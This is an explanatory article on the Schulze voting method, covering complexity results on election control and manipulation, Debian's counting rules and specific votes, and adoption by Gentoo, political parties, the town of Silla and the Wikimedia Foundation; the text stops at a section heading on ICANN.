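In the first version of their 2012 preprint, Menton and Singh claimed that blocking a candidate by adding or deleting others was easy under the Schulze method. They removed both claims from later versions, and their 2013 conference paper listed the problems as open. The conference paper also contained a faulty proof that electing a candidate by deleting others is hard.

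Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) found and repaired the fault in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*. The original proof turns a logical formula into an election in which the organiser should be able to elect P exactly when some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. Their counterexample is the formula "(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z)". It is true when x and y are true, but the organiser cannot make P win with the two deletions allowed.

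Every victory in the constructed election had a margin of 2, so deleting the intended candidates cut the main paths to P but left detours of the same strength. Maushagen and colleagues raised the margins on the main paths to 4, left the detours at 2, and gave P return paths of strength 2. A surviving detour now only ties with P's path back, so P still wins. Curtis Menton agreed with the correction in an email in December 2023.

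They also tried to restore one of the withdrawn claims, that it is easy to prevent a candidate from even sharing first place by deleting other candidates. They argue that one can take each possible challenger in turn and delete only the candidates who beat that challenger directly. Supposedly, this never takes more deletions than necessary.

An eight-candidate example shows that a Schulze election can be manipulated. W beats X and Y by 4. A, B, C, D and E form a circle in which each beats the next two by 4. X beats C, D and E by 4, Y beats A and B by 4, and each candidate in the circle beats W by 2. The other pairs tie. W wins because it has a path of strength 4 to every other candidate, and no path back to W is stronger than 2.

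Deleting X and Y makes W lose, because W then loses to all five remaining candidates. But whichever of the five is the challenger loses directly to three candidates, and W keeps a path of strength 4 to the challenger until all three are deleted. X and Y can't be challengers, because W beats them directly. The procedure sketched in an earlier workshop version of the paper therefore finds no solution with a limit of two deletions, although one exists.

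The repair of the hardness proof doesn't depend on this argument, but the supposedly easy case still needs a sound proof. Maushagen and colleagues also leave two related problems open: blocking a candidate by adding others, and deleting candidates merely to prevent a sole victory.

### When parties choose their nominees

Parties can affect the result before anyone votes, through their choice of nominee. Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026) study elections in which each party nominates one of its members and voters then choose among the nominees by the Schulze method. They ask whether a party can finish first, alone or tied, for at least one combination of nominees, and whether it has a nominee who does so whomever the other parties choose.

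With two voters, both questions are easy to answer. One candidate beats another only if both voters agree, so a nominee wins unless another nominee ranks higher on both ballots. A nominee can therefore win if every other party has at least one candidate who does not rank higher on both ballots. The nominee is certain to win if no candidate from another party ranks higher on both.

With three or more voters, both questions become hard. The first is NP-complete even if no party has more than two members. The second is coNP-complete, the corresponding class for questions about whether something holds in every case. The proof for the second requires parties of up to three members when the number of voters is odd, and up to two when it is even. Jörg Rothe and Jana Woitaschik had earlier proved hardness for parties of up to three members, but without limiting the number of voters.

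The second question is easy to answer under minimax, according to *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026). To check whether a rival could overtake a nominee, one looks for a third candidate who beats the nominee heavily, then picks from every other party the member who does worst against the rival. Under the Schulze method, these choices affect one another, because a path may run through several parties' nominees.

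Despite these results, the calculation can be manageable for a party with two possible nominees. If five parties have two each, there are only 32 combinations to check. The party would have more trouble predicting how voters would rank all ten people.

### How often could manipulation succeed?

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) measures how often some coalition could get a result that all its members prefer. On this measure, the Schulze method and ranked pairs are almost indistinguishable, although they differ in computational complexity.

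A winner is safe under either rule if, for any two rivals, more voters rank the winner above both than prefer the first rival to the winner. In the 19-voter election, seven voters rank A above both rivals and eight prefer B to A, so A doesn't meet this condition. If A had met it, no third candidate could have beaten A by as much as A beat B, so the path through C would have been too weak.

Durand applies the test to a model in which each voter adopts one common ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate, the share who rank the leading candidate above two given rivals is θ + (1 − θ)/3, and the share who prefer a given rival to the leader is (1 − θ)/2. The first share is larger when θ is greater than 1/7.

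As the electorate grows, the chance that a coalition can manipulate the Schulze method falls towards zero above that threshold and rises towards certainty below it. Minimax and ranked pairs have the same threshold. With five candidates, the threshold is 3/13 for first-past-the-post and 1/2 for the Borda count, so those rules need more agreement among voters to be safe. For instant-runoff voting, it is zero. With three candidates, the Schulze method and first-past-the-post have the same threshold.

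Durand also tested the rules on rankings derived from Netflix film ratings and on data from 162 political elections collected by FairVote, an American voting-reform group. In elections with at least five candidates, the rates for Schulze, minimax and ranked pairs differed by less than half a percentage point in each collection. Manipulation was possible much less often in the political elections than in the film ratings. Instant-runoff voting was the most resistant, with a rate below 12% in the Netflix data for every number of candidates.

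These rates measure how often a perfectly informed coalition could have manipulated the result if nobody else had reacted, so successful manipulation should be rarer. Many of the political ballots were also incomplete, and Durand filled in the missing ranks at random.

*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) argues that manipulators of minimax would need to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote, would probably hurt themselves if they guessed wrong, and in most real elections would have to explain a complex plan to hundreds or thousands of people. The argument also applies to the Schulze method, which offers nearly the same opportunities for manipulation. It is weaker for a small committee, where a few members who know their colleagues' views can agree on how to vote before the meeting.

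## How do open-source projects use the method in their rules?

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, adopted the Schulze method in June 2003 and is the earliest user on Schulze's list. Its members, who call themselves developers and number about 1,000, elect a project leader every year and settle disputed policies by general resolution. They count both kinds of vote with CSSD, the dropping procedure that gives the same winners as comparing paths. Before that count begins, however, they drop every option that fails a quorum or a majority test, which can eliminate a Condorcet winner. This happened in 2008. (Debian's rules call the candidates "options", whether they are people or proposals.)

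### The old rule and the debate of 2000

Debian's first constitution, from December 1998, used a procedure named "Concorde Vote Counting", apparently a slip for Condorcet. The counters first discarded every option that lost a head-to-head comparison with any other option. An option that beat all the others won. If several options remained, the counters chose among them by the single transferable vote (STV).

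When the options form a cycle, the first step discards all of them. Norman Petry showed this with an example of 90 voters in *'Concorde' Voting Method and Circular Ties* (2000), a message to Debian's voting list. If 25 voters rank A > B > C, 30 rank B > C > A and 35 rank C > A > B, then A beats B by 60 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 35 and C beats A by 65 to 25. Each option loses to another, so none remain for the STV step. The Schulze method elects C, because C's only defeat, to B, is the weakest of the three.

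Petry was answering Darren Benham, a developer who didn't see what Debian would gain from a laborious change to its constitution. In Petry's simulations, about one vote in twenty produced a cycle. He expected Debian to have one within a few years and predicted that people would then argue for whichever remedy would elect the option they already preferred.

Michael Ossipoff criticised using STV to resolve cycles. His example appears in Manoj Srivastava's summary of the debate, *RFD: Reviving Constitutional amendment* (2002). In it, 40 voters rank only A, 25 rank only B, and 35 rank C first and B second.

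| Link | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 60 to 40 | 20 |
| A beats C | 40 to 35 | 5 |
| C beats B | 35 to 25 | 10 |

If A's supporters had listed B as their second choice, B would have beaten C by 65 to 35 and been the Condorcet winner. They create a cycle by leaving B off. STV then eliminates B, who has the fewest first preferences, and elects A, so the voters who caused the cycle benefit from it. CSSD with winning votes, the version Debian chose, drops C's victory over B and elects B. CSSD with margins would drop A's victory over C and elect C.

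Some developers liked STV. Raul Miller argued that a voter's second and third choices shouldn't weaken the first. Buddha Buck replied, in *Re: Condorcet Voting and Supermajorities* (2000), that supporters of Condorcet rules aimed instead to overrule as few voters as possible. Buck listed seven ways to break a cycle and reported that specialists apparently considered Tideman's ranked pairs the best.

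Miller nevertheless proposed an amendment to the voting rules that December. *Superseded: Constitutional amendment* (2000) reports that he withdrew it to wait for recommendations from a committee around Petry. The committee, which included people from Debian and the Election-Methods list, voted for CSSD.

The case for urgency was weak. Anthony Towns pointed out in the same 2002 summary that the 2001 leader election had the same winner under every counting method, and that none of the awkward cases had come up. But the old wording had already caused trouble with incomplete ballots. In 2001, the counters took a ballot that ranked only A, B and C to express no preference between any of them and D or E, so a ballot that ranked only one candidate had no effect.

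Srivastava proposed the new rule in May 2003. By 20 June, 144 developers had voted for it and 16 against, according to Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003). The rule needed a three-to-one majority and, because Debian had 804 developers at the time, at least 43 supporters.

Ten years later, Ossipoff told the project that he now knew of better rules, but Debian kept CSSD. He still thought well of CSSD if voters ranked sincerely, but given strategic voting, he preferred a rule called Schwartz Woodall.

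### The count today, step by step

The current *Debian Constitution* (2022) sets out the count as follows.

1. **Ballots.** Voters rank the options, with ties and omissions allowed as usual. Nearly every ballot includes a default option, "None of the above".
2. **Quorum.** The counters drop every option that too few voters rank above the default. The threshold is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers.
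3. **Majority.** They drop every option that fails to beat the default by the required ratio. Most options only need more voters for than against. An option that amends the constitution or replaces a founding document, such as the Debian Social Contract, needs three to one. Overruling Debian's Technical Committee takes two to one.
4. **CSSD.** They apply the dropping procedure to the remaining options and measure victories by winning votes.
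5. **Casting vote.** If several options still tie, the project leader picks one of them.

The default option lets voters mark which options they find acceptable. If "None of the above" wins a leader election, the project holds the election again. After the third step, every other option still in the count beats the default head to head, so the default can win only if all the others have dropped out, and it is never part of a cycle.

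The second step, which Debian calls a quorum, depends on how many voters prefer an option to the default, not on turnout. With 991 developers, the threshold is 47.2, so an option needs 48 such voters. If 300 people vote and only 40 of them prefer an option to the default, the counters drop that option.

The leader has an ordinary vote and the casting vote. The casting vote applies to every vote by the developers, so a leader who tied for first place while seeking re-election could apparently choose the winner. The Technical Committee, which has at most eight members, uses the same count with a quorum of two and a casting vote for its chair. When it elects the chair, there is no default option or casting vote, and ties are settled at random.

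The difference between "more than" and "at least" matters for a small committee. The 2003 text required strictly more than three votes in favor for each vote against, so a committee of eight that split 6 to 2, exactly three to one, fell short. *General Resolution: Update Standard Resolution Procedure* contains the amendment that made an exact ratio sufficient. Armstrong (2016) closed the complaint in *Resolved with the passing of 2015/vote_003* after the amendment passed.

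Debian developers vote by email, and a program called Devotee counts the ballots. Nobody sees the totals while voting is open. Afterwards, the project secretary publishes every ballot without the voter's name, so anyone can repeat the count and developers can check that their own ballot is included. *The Debian Voting System* describes an independent program by Jochen Voss that reads the published ballots.

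### Which guarantees survive the extra tests?

Voss concludes that the quorum and the supermajority remove most of the good properties of Condorcet voting. The clearest loss is the guarantee that an option wins if it beats every other option head-to-head. In an example from *Quorum in the Debian Voting System*, also by Voss, 25 people vote, and at least 20 must prefer an option to the default for it to stay in the count. Fifteen rank B first, A second and the default last, while ten rank A first, the default second and B last. B beats both A and the default by 15 to 10, but 15 is below the quorum, so the counters drop B and A wins.

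Voss regards this as a defect and would prefer a quorum based on total turnout. B would then win in this example, because 25 people voted. Debian's present rule is still an improvement on the 1998 rule, which chose the winner first and then checked the quorum. Under the 1998 rule, B would have won the comparison but failed the check, leaving the default in place even though all 25 voters prefer A to the default.

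A second example shows how dropping an option that can't win may still decide who does.

| Link | With 53 voters | With 54 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 28 to 25 | 28 to 26 |
| B beats C | 30 to 23 | 31 to 23 |
| C beats A | 29 to 5 | 30 to 5 |
| A beats E | E dropped | 38 to 11 |
| E beats B | E dropped | 35 to 19 |

An option needs 45 supporters, and E has 44. Without E, A's victory over B is the weakest in the cycle, so B wins. If one more voter ranks the options B, C, A, E, default, that ballot gives E its 45th supporter. A now has a path to B through E with links of 38 and 35, while B's path back through C has links of 31 and 30. The extra ballot therefore makes A win, even though it ranks B first. As Voss acknowledges, an extra vote can backfire under the plain method too, but the quorum creates more ways for this to happen.

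In the debate before Debian adopted the method, Nick Phillips objected that a beaten option could win only because the real winner had missed the quorum. Miller replied in Debian's *Re: Constitutional amendment* (2003) that the proposal treated options that missed a supermajority the same way, and asked why people accepted it in that case. Another participant considered departures from the Condorcet winner a feature of the proposal, which Nerode disputed in *Re: Constitutional amendment* (2003).

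The Schulze method keeps more of its properties under these rules than Voss's summary suggests. In *Per-option quorum* (2011), Voss finds that extra support still can't hurt a winner under a quorum. The same is true of the majority test. Moving an option up the ballots can only improve its own result against the default, and it doesn't change the other options' results against the default. The same rivals therefore remain in the count, where the Schulze method already ensures that extra support can't hurt a winner. If the default itself moves up, more options may drop out, which can only help it.

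The method also remains independent of clones if all the clones need the same majority. Every voter ranks the default either above all of them or below all of them, so they pass or fail both tests together. The result can change when clones need different majorities. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a policy that would amend the constitution. That is less than the required three-to-one majority, so the default wins. If someone adds a version that achieves the same thing without an amendment, 60 votes are enough and that version wins.

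### The Condorcet winner that lost in 2008

In 2008, Debian had to decide whether to release its next version, nicknamed Lenny, with firmware that didn't meet Debian's standards for free software. Firmware is the software that runs inside components such as network cards, and manufacturers often keep its source code to themselves. Debian's *vote 003 results* lists how many voters preferred each of the seven options to each of the others.

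Option 2, which would have allowed the release with proprietary firmware, beat all six other options, including the default, then called "Further discussion". But it needed a three-to-one majority over the default and got only 224 votes to 129, so the counters dropped it. Linux Magazine's *Votes Are in* reported that the developers had chosen option 5, which was to assume that the firmware complied with its licence unless someone proved otherwise.

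Option 5 won even though it had lost to three of its six rivals and there was no cycle. Option 2 had beaten it by 171 to 105, option 3 by 137 to 128, and option 4 by 160 to 135. Options 3 and 4 both met the quorum and beat the default option, so they can only have dropped out because they also needed a supermajority.

A supermajority requirement normally protects the existing rules against a majority that wants to change them. Here, when an option failed the test, a less popular option that needed a smaller majority won, rather than the status quo. Deciding which options need a three-to-one majority can therefore change the result. Linux Magazine also reported that an uproar over the options had led Srivastava, by then the project secretary, to resign.

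An amendment proposed under the same title as the 2015 change would have applied the supermajority test after the winner was chosen. Under that rule, option 2 would have won the comparison but failed the test. The default would then have won, unless the rules specified another consequence. The current constitution still applies the test first.

### A worked example from 2022

In 2022, Debian's developers again had to make decisions about firmware: whether the official installer should include proprietary firmware, whether to keep offering an installer without it, and whether to amend the Social Contract, in which Debian promises to remain entirely free. Debian's *General Resolution: non-free firmware* (2022) lists the options.

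| Option | Proposal | Against "None of the above" | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One installer, with firmware | 264 to 91 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | Two installers, recommending the one with firmware | 291 to 63 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | Allow installers with firmware alongside the free one | 306 to 51 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | Keep such installers out of Debian | 135 to 197 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | One installer, with firmware, and amend the contract | 289 to 63 | 3 to 1 |
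| 6 | Two installers, and amend the contract | 311 to 42 | 3 to 1 |

All six options had more than the 48 supporters needed. Option 4 lost to the default, so the counters dropped it. Options 5 and 6 passed their supermajority tests with ratios of 4.6 and 7.4. Each row below shows how many voters preferred that option to each of the other remaining options.

| | over 1 | over 2 | over 3 | over 5 | over 6 |
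|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 158 | 206 | 72 | 129 |
| **2** | 170 | – | 235 | 121 | 75 |
| **3** | 144 | 99 | – | 127 | 84 |
| **5** | 229 | 219 | 229 | – | 169 |
| **6** | 216 | 253 | 266 | 163 | – |

Option 5 beat every other option, so it was the Condorcet winner, and the counters didn't have to drop any victories. The other options didn't form a cycle either, since each option beat all those after it in the order 5, 6, 2, 1, 3, "None of the above", 4.

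The result was still close, with option 5 beating option 6 by 169 to 163. If three voters had switched their preference from option 5 to option 6, the two options would have tied and the project leader would have chosen between them. A fourth switch would have made option 6 the winner.

Voters could also have changed the result through the supermajority test. If 26 voters who preferred option 6 had moved option 5 from above "None of the above" to below it, option 5 would have had 263 supporters and 89 opponents. That is just under three to one, so option 5 would have dropped out and option 6 would have won. Without the test, burying option 5 would have required at least 50 voters to move option 2 above it to create a strong enough cycle.

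If 47 supporters of option 5 had moved option 6 below the default in the same way, option 6 would also have failed, and option 2 would have won. Nobody sees the totals during voting, so anyone planning this would have had to guess how many votes they needed.

The same ballots show why the 2003 reform changed how supermajorities work. Towns had thought the old rule might require an option to win by three to one against every rival, not just the default. On that reading, the counters would have divided option 6's votes by three in each comparison with options 1 and 2. Option 1 would then have beaten option 6, option 6 would have beaten option 2, and option 2 would have beaten option 1. The rule would have created a cycle that wasn't in the voters' preferences, and its first step would have discarded all three options.

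Ian Jackson, a developer, thought that the best option might have been missing from the ballot, a problem that independence of clones can't fix. In a reply to *General Resolution: non-free firmware: results* (2022), he suggested that a proposal to amend the contract and recommend the installer with firmware, while keeping the free one, would have won. He noted that option 2, which recommended that installer, had beaten option 1 by 12 votes. This gives his view some support, but option 6, which combined an amended contract with two installers, lost. The missing proposal would have differed from option 6 mainly in how prominently Debian displayed each installer.

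### Has a Debian vote ever had a cycle?

The published tallies of several contested votes contain no cycle at the top. These include the votes of 2008 and 2022 and an earlier one, *General Resolution: Handling source-less firmware in the Linux kernel*, in which one option beat both of the others. One of the losing options needed a three-to-one majority and fell short at 199 to 111, but it would have lost anyway, because the winner beat it by 196 to 110. In 2021, when Debian debated a statement about the free-software activist Richard Stallman, the option to say nothing beat all seven others, according to Electorama's *Debian 2021 General Resolution 001*.

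Debian's *gr sarge results* shows that a seven-option vote in 2004 also ended with a single option in the Schwartz set, though margins of two and six votes decided some lower places.

Leader elections have also been close. *Why Debian elections are currently uniquely important real-world data*, a page from a group that promotes range voting, recounts the 2003 election under ten methods or groups of methods. First-past-the-post and instant-runoff voting elected Robinson, while every Condorcet method elected Michlmayr. We would expect the Condorcet methods to agree if there were no cycle, but their agreement doesn't rule one out.

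The drafting of the options and the majority each one needed decided Debian's most disputed results, not the procedure for breaking cycles. These five votes are too few to show that Debian has never had a cycle, or to contradict Petry's estimate. If one vote in twenty has a cycle, the chance of finding none in five votes is still about 77%.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

Debian's list of decided votes contains only one for 2025, the leader election. Andreas Tille won a second term, as LWN's *Debian Project Leader Election 2025 results* (2025) reported. In 2026, Sruthi Chandran was the only person to stand, according to Debian (2026), in *Debian Project Leader Elections 2026*. With one candidate and "None of the above", the method amounts to a yes-or-no vote. Chandran won, and 347 of the 1,039 developers took part, according to Giraud (2026), in *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over,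 Sruthi Chandran elected!*

In the general resolution of August 2026, Debian developers used the method to choose among eight proposals on contributions written with large language models, plus the default. Several proposals were variations on one another. In *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian* (2026), options 2, 4 and 5 all let contributors use such tools but held them responsible for what they submitted. Options 2 and 4 also called for disclosure, while option 5 only encouraged it. Option 6 asked contributors to avoid the tools where practical.

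Voters cast 425 ballots, and option 5 won by beating every other option. Its closest contest was with option 2, which it beat by 203 to 148, according to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026). A ban through the Social Contract needed a three-to-one majority over the default option, but voters preferred the default by 257 to 144. Again there was no cycle. The closest contest of the whole vote was for second place, with option 2 beating option 6 by 178 to 173.

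Under first-past-the-post, supporters of the permissive options would have risked splitting their vote.

### Gentoo, Ubuntu, KDE, OpenStack and Kubernetes

Other large projects took up the method after Debian. Schulze gives these adoption dates and approximate sizes.

| Project | What it makes | Adopted | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | A Linux-based operating system | May 2005 | 200 |
| Ubuntu | An operating system based on Debian | July 2008 | 700 |
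| KDE | A desktop environment and applications | August 2008 | 150 |
| OpenStack | Software for running cloud services | November 2010 | 3,500 |

Schulze also lists Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, as a current user in October 2026, but gives no adoption date. An adoption date shows only that a project chose the method. The project's charter may no longer require it, and the project may not use it for every decision. Schulze has an interest in listing many users because the method is his own.

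Gentoo has used the method in at least one election. Its message explaining the count describes the same dropping procedure that Debian uses, typically with a casting vote to settle a remaining tie. No cycle occurred among that election's 13 winners.

### Why a majority can take every seat

Debian elects one leader, and its Technical Committee isn't elected by the developers at large. Other projects fill several seats at once, but the single-winner Schulze method wasn't designed for that. A project might give the seats to the highest-placed candidates in the Schulze ranking, or elect one winner, remove that person and count again. Either way, a united majority can win every seat.

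Suppose 100 voters fill three seats. Sixty rank the candidates A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and forty rank them B1, B2, B3, A1, A2, A3. Each A beats each B by 60 to 40, so no B has a chain of victories to any A. The Schulze ranking puts all three A's first, so they take all the seats and the forty voters who prefer the B's elect nobody. Removing each winner and recounting gives the same result, because the remaining A's still beat all the B's.

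Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only who comes first. If the majority had nominated A1 alone, the B's would have taken the other two seats on the board. By adding two clones, the majority wins those seats too.

Schulze has a separate method, Schulze STV, for elections with several winners. It compares whole sets of winners. When two sets differ by one member, it calculates how many voters can support each member of one set over the candidate that set leaves out, without counting any voter's support twice.

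In the example, {A1, A2, A3} competes with {A1, A2, B1}. Only 60 voters prefer any of the A's to B1, so the three A's can have 20 supporters each. All 100 voters prefer A1 and A2 to A3, and 40 prefer B1 to A3, so the voters can be divided equally among A1, A2 and B1, with about 33 each. The set {A1, A2, B1} therefore wins by 33 to 20. It also beats {A1, B1, B2} by 30 to 20, so the majority gets two seats and the minority one.

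A project may still prefer the single-winner ranking if it has no lasting factions and wants every board member to be acceptable to most voters. But a project with lasting factions needs a proportional method, and a rule that names only "the Schulze method" doesn't specify which of the two the counters should use.

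## Where else has the method been used, and who has abandoned it?

Outside free software, a Spanish town, several political parties, the Wikimedia Foundation and a council that helps to govern the internet have used the Schulze method, though some have since changed to another rule. In October 2026, Schulze counted more than 200 organisations with over four million members as users. But most of those members belong to organisations that he lists only because their meeting or reviewing software offers the method.

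### Silla's popular surveys

The council of Silla, a town of about 20,000 people near Valencia, held its first *Enquesta Popular*, or popular survey, from 22 to 26 February 2016. It used the Schulze method only for questions that asked residents to rank the answers. The local press reported about 2,000 participants in the first two days. Silla en Democracia, the small party that promoted the survey, put the final turnout at 27%, against about 10% in similar votes elsewhere in Spain, but it was praising its own project. One question concerned bullfighting events, which probably drew more people than the Schulze method did.

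Schulze writes that Silla adopted the method for referendums, but the votes seem to be advisory. Spanish law requires the national government's permission for a formal municipal referendum, and the council called its votes surveys. *Método de Schulze*, an economics dissertation by Gómez Álvarez (2018), describes them as a way to consult residents and mentions no duty to carry out the results.

Another survey, in February 2017, covered how often parking should switch from one side of the street to the other, how to use a civic centre and what to do with money raised for Syrian refugees. Gómez Álvarez recounted the 605 votes on the refugee money.

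| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| Camps near Syria beat organisations helping refugees in Spain | 302 to 289 |
| Camps near Syria beat keeping the money in case refugees came to Silla | 347 to 241 |
| Organisations in Spain beat keeping the money | 342 to 255 |

The camps beat both alternatives, so every Condorcet rule would have chosen them. The Borda count also chose them. But the vote was close, and seven voters could have reversed the result by moving the organisations in Spain above the camps.

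The council had explained in 2016 that it chose the Schulze method because it finds the option that an absolute majority prefers to each of the others. The method cannot always do this, because such an option may not exist. Even in this vote, only 302 of 605 voters, just under half, preferred the camps to the organisations in Spain, and another 14 had no preference between the two.

Ranking may still have mattered, because head-to-head totals don't show how many first choices each option had. The invented ballots below match all the totals.

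| First choice | Voters | Rest of the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in Spain | 182 | 165 rank the camps second, 17 rank nothing else |
| Camps | 182 | 160 rank the organisations second, 14 rank keeping the money second, 8 rank nothing else |
| Keep the money | 241 | 120 rank the camps second, 107 rank the organisations second, 14 rank nothing else |

On these ballots, first-past-the-post would have kept the money in the council's account, although that option lost both of its head-to-head contests. The real ballots may have looked quite different. The recount shows that the procedure for breaking cycles didn't affect the result, but it can't show whether single-cross ballots would have produced the same one.

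Salvador Mestre, the councillor in charge, told Gómez Álvarez that residents could vote online or on paper. An official crossed paper voters off an electronic register, and staff then typed their ballots into the online system. Few people spoiled their ballots. Mestre thought voters only needed to understand how to rank the options, since most Spaniards don't know how their parliament's seats are calculated either. Gómez Álvarez was less confident and warned that people lose interest in a count they can't follow. He recommended the method for small electorates choosing among no more than five to seven options.

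Interest in the surveys seems to have fallen. The 605 voters of 2017 were equal to about 4% of the 14,377 people on Silla's electoral roll in 2023. Schulze cites press reports of one more survey, on *tir i arrossegament*, a Valencian sport in which horses drag loaded carts over sand. But the method lost its main local sponsor in 2019, when Silla en Democracia won 3.15% of the vote and no seat, according to the newspaper El Punt Avui's page *Eleccions Municipals 2023* (2023). The party doesn't appear among the 2023 results.

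### What it might do in a national election

Gómez Álvarez also applied the method to Spain's general election of June 2016, treating it as a presidential election. The conservative PP had 7.9 million votes, the socialist PSOE 5.4 million, the left-wing Unidos Podemos 5.0 million and the centrist Ciudadanos 3.1 million. He assumed that all supporters of a party ranked the parties the same way. In his rankings, PP and Ciudadanos voters put each other's party second, as did PSOE and Unidos Podemos voters, and the two left-wing parties' voters preferred Ciudadanos to the PP.

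Ciudadanos wins, although it came last of the four. It beats the PP by 13.6 million to 7.9 million and each of the left-wing parties by 11.0 million to 10.5 million. Supporters of Condorcet rules would consider this a broadly acceptable compromise, but a PP voter would see the smallest party taking the presidency from the largest.

This is a thought experiment based on assumed rankings, but the result would survive some changes to them. If 300,000 PP voters instead preferred the PSOE to Ciudadanos, the three parties would form a cycle: the PSOE would narrowly beat Ciudadanos, Ciudadanos would beat the PP, and the PP would beat the PSOE. The Schulze method would still elect Ciudadanos, because 11.03 million voters support the weakest link in its path to the PSOE through the PP, while 10.77 million support the PSOE's direct victory over Ciudadanos. For the PSOE to win, about 556,000 PP voters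 would have to switch.

### Podemos and the Five Star Movement

Podemos, a Spanish left-wing party with about 520,000 members, is the largest party on Schulze's list. Schulze says it has used the method since January 2017, but that is hard to reconcile with its national leadership vote the following month, which used DesBorda, a variant of the Borda count. Mestre, who was also a local Podemos leader, criticised DesBorda for exaggerating the strength of the biggest lists.

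The documented use is regional. Gómez Álvarez reports that a faction co-founded by Mestre persuaded Podemos to approve the Schulze method in Murcia and the Valencian Community. In Valencia, the rules reserved it for choosing among closed four-person slates, each with a spokesperson and three deputies. The party used STV to fill larger bodies and order its election lists. This division was sensible because only one slate could win, while the other votes had several seats or places to fill.

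By 2024, the Valencian party had changed its practice for at least one important vote. Podemos' *Resultados del escrutinio de la votación 191083* (2024) lists the counting method for the head of the list in its regional assembly as "block voting or plurality" (translated from Spanish). The 2,763 members who voted could each choose only one option.

Italy's Five Star Movement has about 120,000 members, and Schulze dates its use of the method from October 2013. His references are mostly about local groups choosing candidates for mayor, in towns such as Montemurlo, Campobasso and Fondi. They are good evidence that those groups used the method, but they don't show that the national movement ever adopted it.

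### How LiquidFeedback chooses among drafts

Many organisations use the method through LiquidFeedback, a program that a group of Berlin developers released in 2009. It lets members write proposals together and vote on them online.

1. A member submits a draft. Others can suggest changes or submit competing drafts on the same issue, and members can support more than one.
2. If the issue attracts enough support, the authors revise their drafts during a discussion period, after which the texts are final.
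3. Members rank the drafts that still have enough support and mark which of them they prefer to the status quo. Members can also delegate their votes to someone they trust.
4. The program ranks the drafts by the Schulze method and selects the highest-placed one that has the required majority over the status quo.

Protection against clones is especially useful here because anyone can copy a rival's draft, change a few words and submit it.

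Delegation can weaken this protection. If a member with 30 delegated votes plus their own ranks a rival between two near-clones, the near-clones are separated on 31 ballots. The guarantee for near-clones would then require the winner to lead every rival by more than 62 votes, rather than more than two if only one member without delegated votes had separated them.

### The Pirate parties

The Pirate parties, which campaign for looser copyright law and online privacy, were early and enthusiastic users. Schulze says the German party adopted the method in May 2010, but this is the only entry in his dated chronology for which he cites no document, and "adopted" covers two different practices.

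The federal party and 11 of its 16 regional branches used LiquidFeedback for non-binding internal polls. Separately, party branches in five Berlin boroughs adopted the Schulze method in 2010 and 2011 to choose election candidates, as did Berlin's state party in 2011 and the Regensburg branch in 2012. The candidate votes had direct consequences, but they aren't evidence that the federal party chose its own candidates this way.

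The Swedish Pirate Party adopted the method in October 2009 for a primary before the 2010 parliamentary election, and published the raw results in January 2010. Because members were ordering a whole list, a united majority could take all the top places, a weakness open-source projects also face when they fill several seats.

The same problem can arise when parties run together. In 2013, Austria's Pirates, its Communist Party and a group called The Change used the method to draw up a joint list for the 2014 European elections, according to Schulze. The Belgian Pirates have done the same with the pro-European party Volt. A small partner that agrees to a single combined ranking risks having no one near the top, unless the partners also agree to share out the places.

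Some of these parties have shrunk by half or more. In a March 2017 draft, Schulze listed 12,000 members for the German party and 4,000 for the Swedish one, but his 2026 figures are 6,000 and 1,800. The Icelandic party still seems active, since Schulze cites a page about its 2026 primaries in Reykjavík, but he also cites the bylaws of three branches that the party's website lists as "dissolved".

### Trials in Turin, San Donà di Piave and Southwark

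Schulze writes that Turin, San Donà di Piave and the London borough of Southwark use the method through WeGovNow, a platform for contact between residents and local government that includes LiquidFeedback. These were the trial sites of an EU-funded research project, and LiquidFeedback's developers said in 2016 that the three places would test and evaluate the platform. Schulze also lists Paris, Athens and, again, Turin through a later project called CO3.

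A place can take part in such a trial without adopting a voting rule. WeGovNow was built around a shared map, and a resident could use it without ranking proposals. Schulze's evidence for all five places is that they used a platform, and he cites no council rule that requires the method. Silla is a stronger case, despite its small size, because its council chose the rule deliberately, announced it in advance and used it more than once.

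Desio, an Italian town of about 42,000 people, is listed as using the Schulze method for participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of the town's money. A single-winner rule is enough only if the money will pay for just one project.

### Why Wikimedia changed its board elections

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, elected board members by approval voting, in which voters mark every acceptable candidate, before it switched to the Schulze method in 2008. It used the Schulze method again in 2009 and 2011. According to Schulze, about 43,000 people could vote in 2011.

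In 2013, the foundation stopped using ranked ballots. Voters marked each candidate "support", "neutral" or "oppose", and the seats went to the candidates with the largest share of support among voters who took a side. This is a simple form of score voting, and it can place one candidate above another whom a clear majority prefers. Suppose 1,000 voters mark two candidates as follows.

| Voters | On A | On B |
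|---|---|---|
| 500 | Support | Neutral |
| 200 | Oppose | Support |
| 50 | Oppose | Neutral |
| 50 | Neutral | Oppose |
| 200 | Neutral | Neutral |

A has 500 supporters and 250 opponents, or 67% support. B has 200 supporters and 50 opponents, or 80% support, so B finishes ahead. Yet 550 voters rate A higher than B, and only 250 rate B higher.

A simpler ballot is a more plausible motive for the change than the number of seats. Ranking a long list of candidates is hard work, and under the 2013 system a voter who knows only a few of them can mark the others "neutral" instead of leaving them tied for last place. The number of seats may have played a part, because the Schulze method is designed to fill one seat, as in 2008, and the 2009 and 2011 elections filled three each. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2013 system also allows a united majority to win every seat. The foundation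 moved in 2021 to STV, which gives sizeable minorities a share of the seats.

The foundation's decision didn't bind Wikipedia's volunteer communities. Schulze lists the Russian and Persian editions as using the method to elect their arbitration committees, which settle disputes between editors. He also lists the English, German, French and Hebrew editions as using it for internal decisions, though he cites a 2008 book for the English edition.

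### The council that fills two ICANN seats

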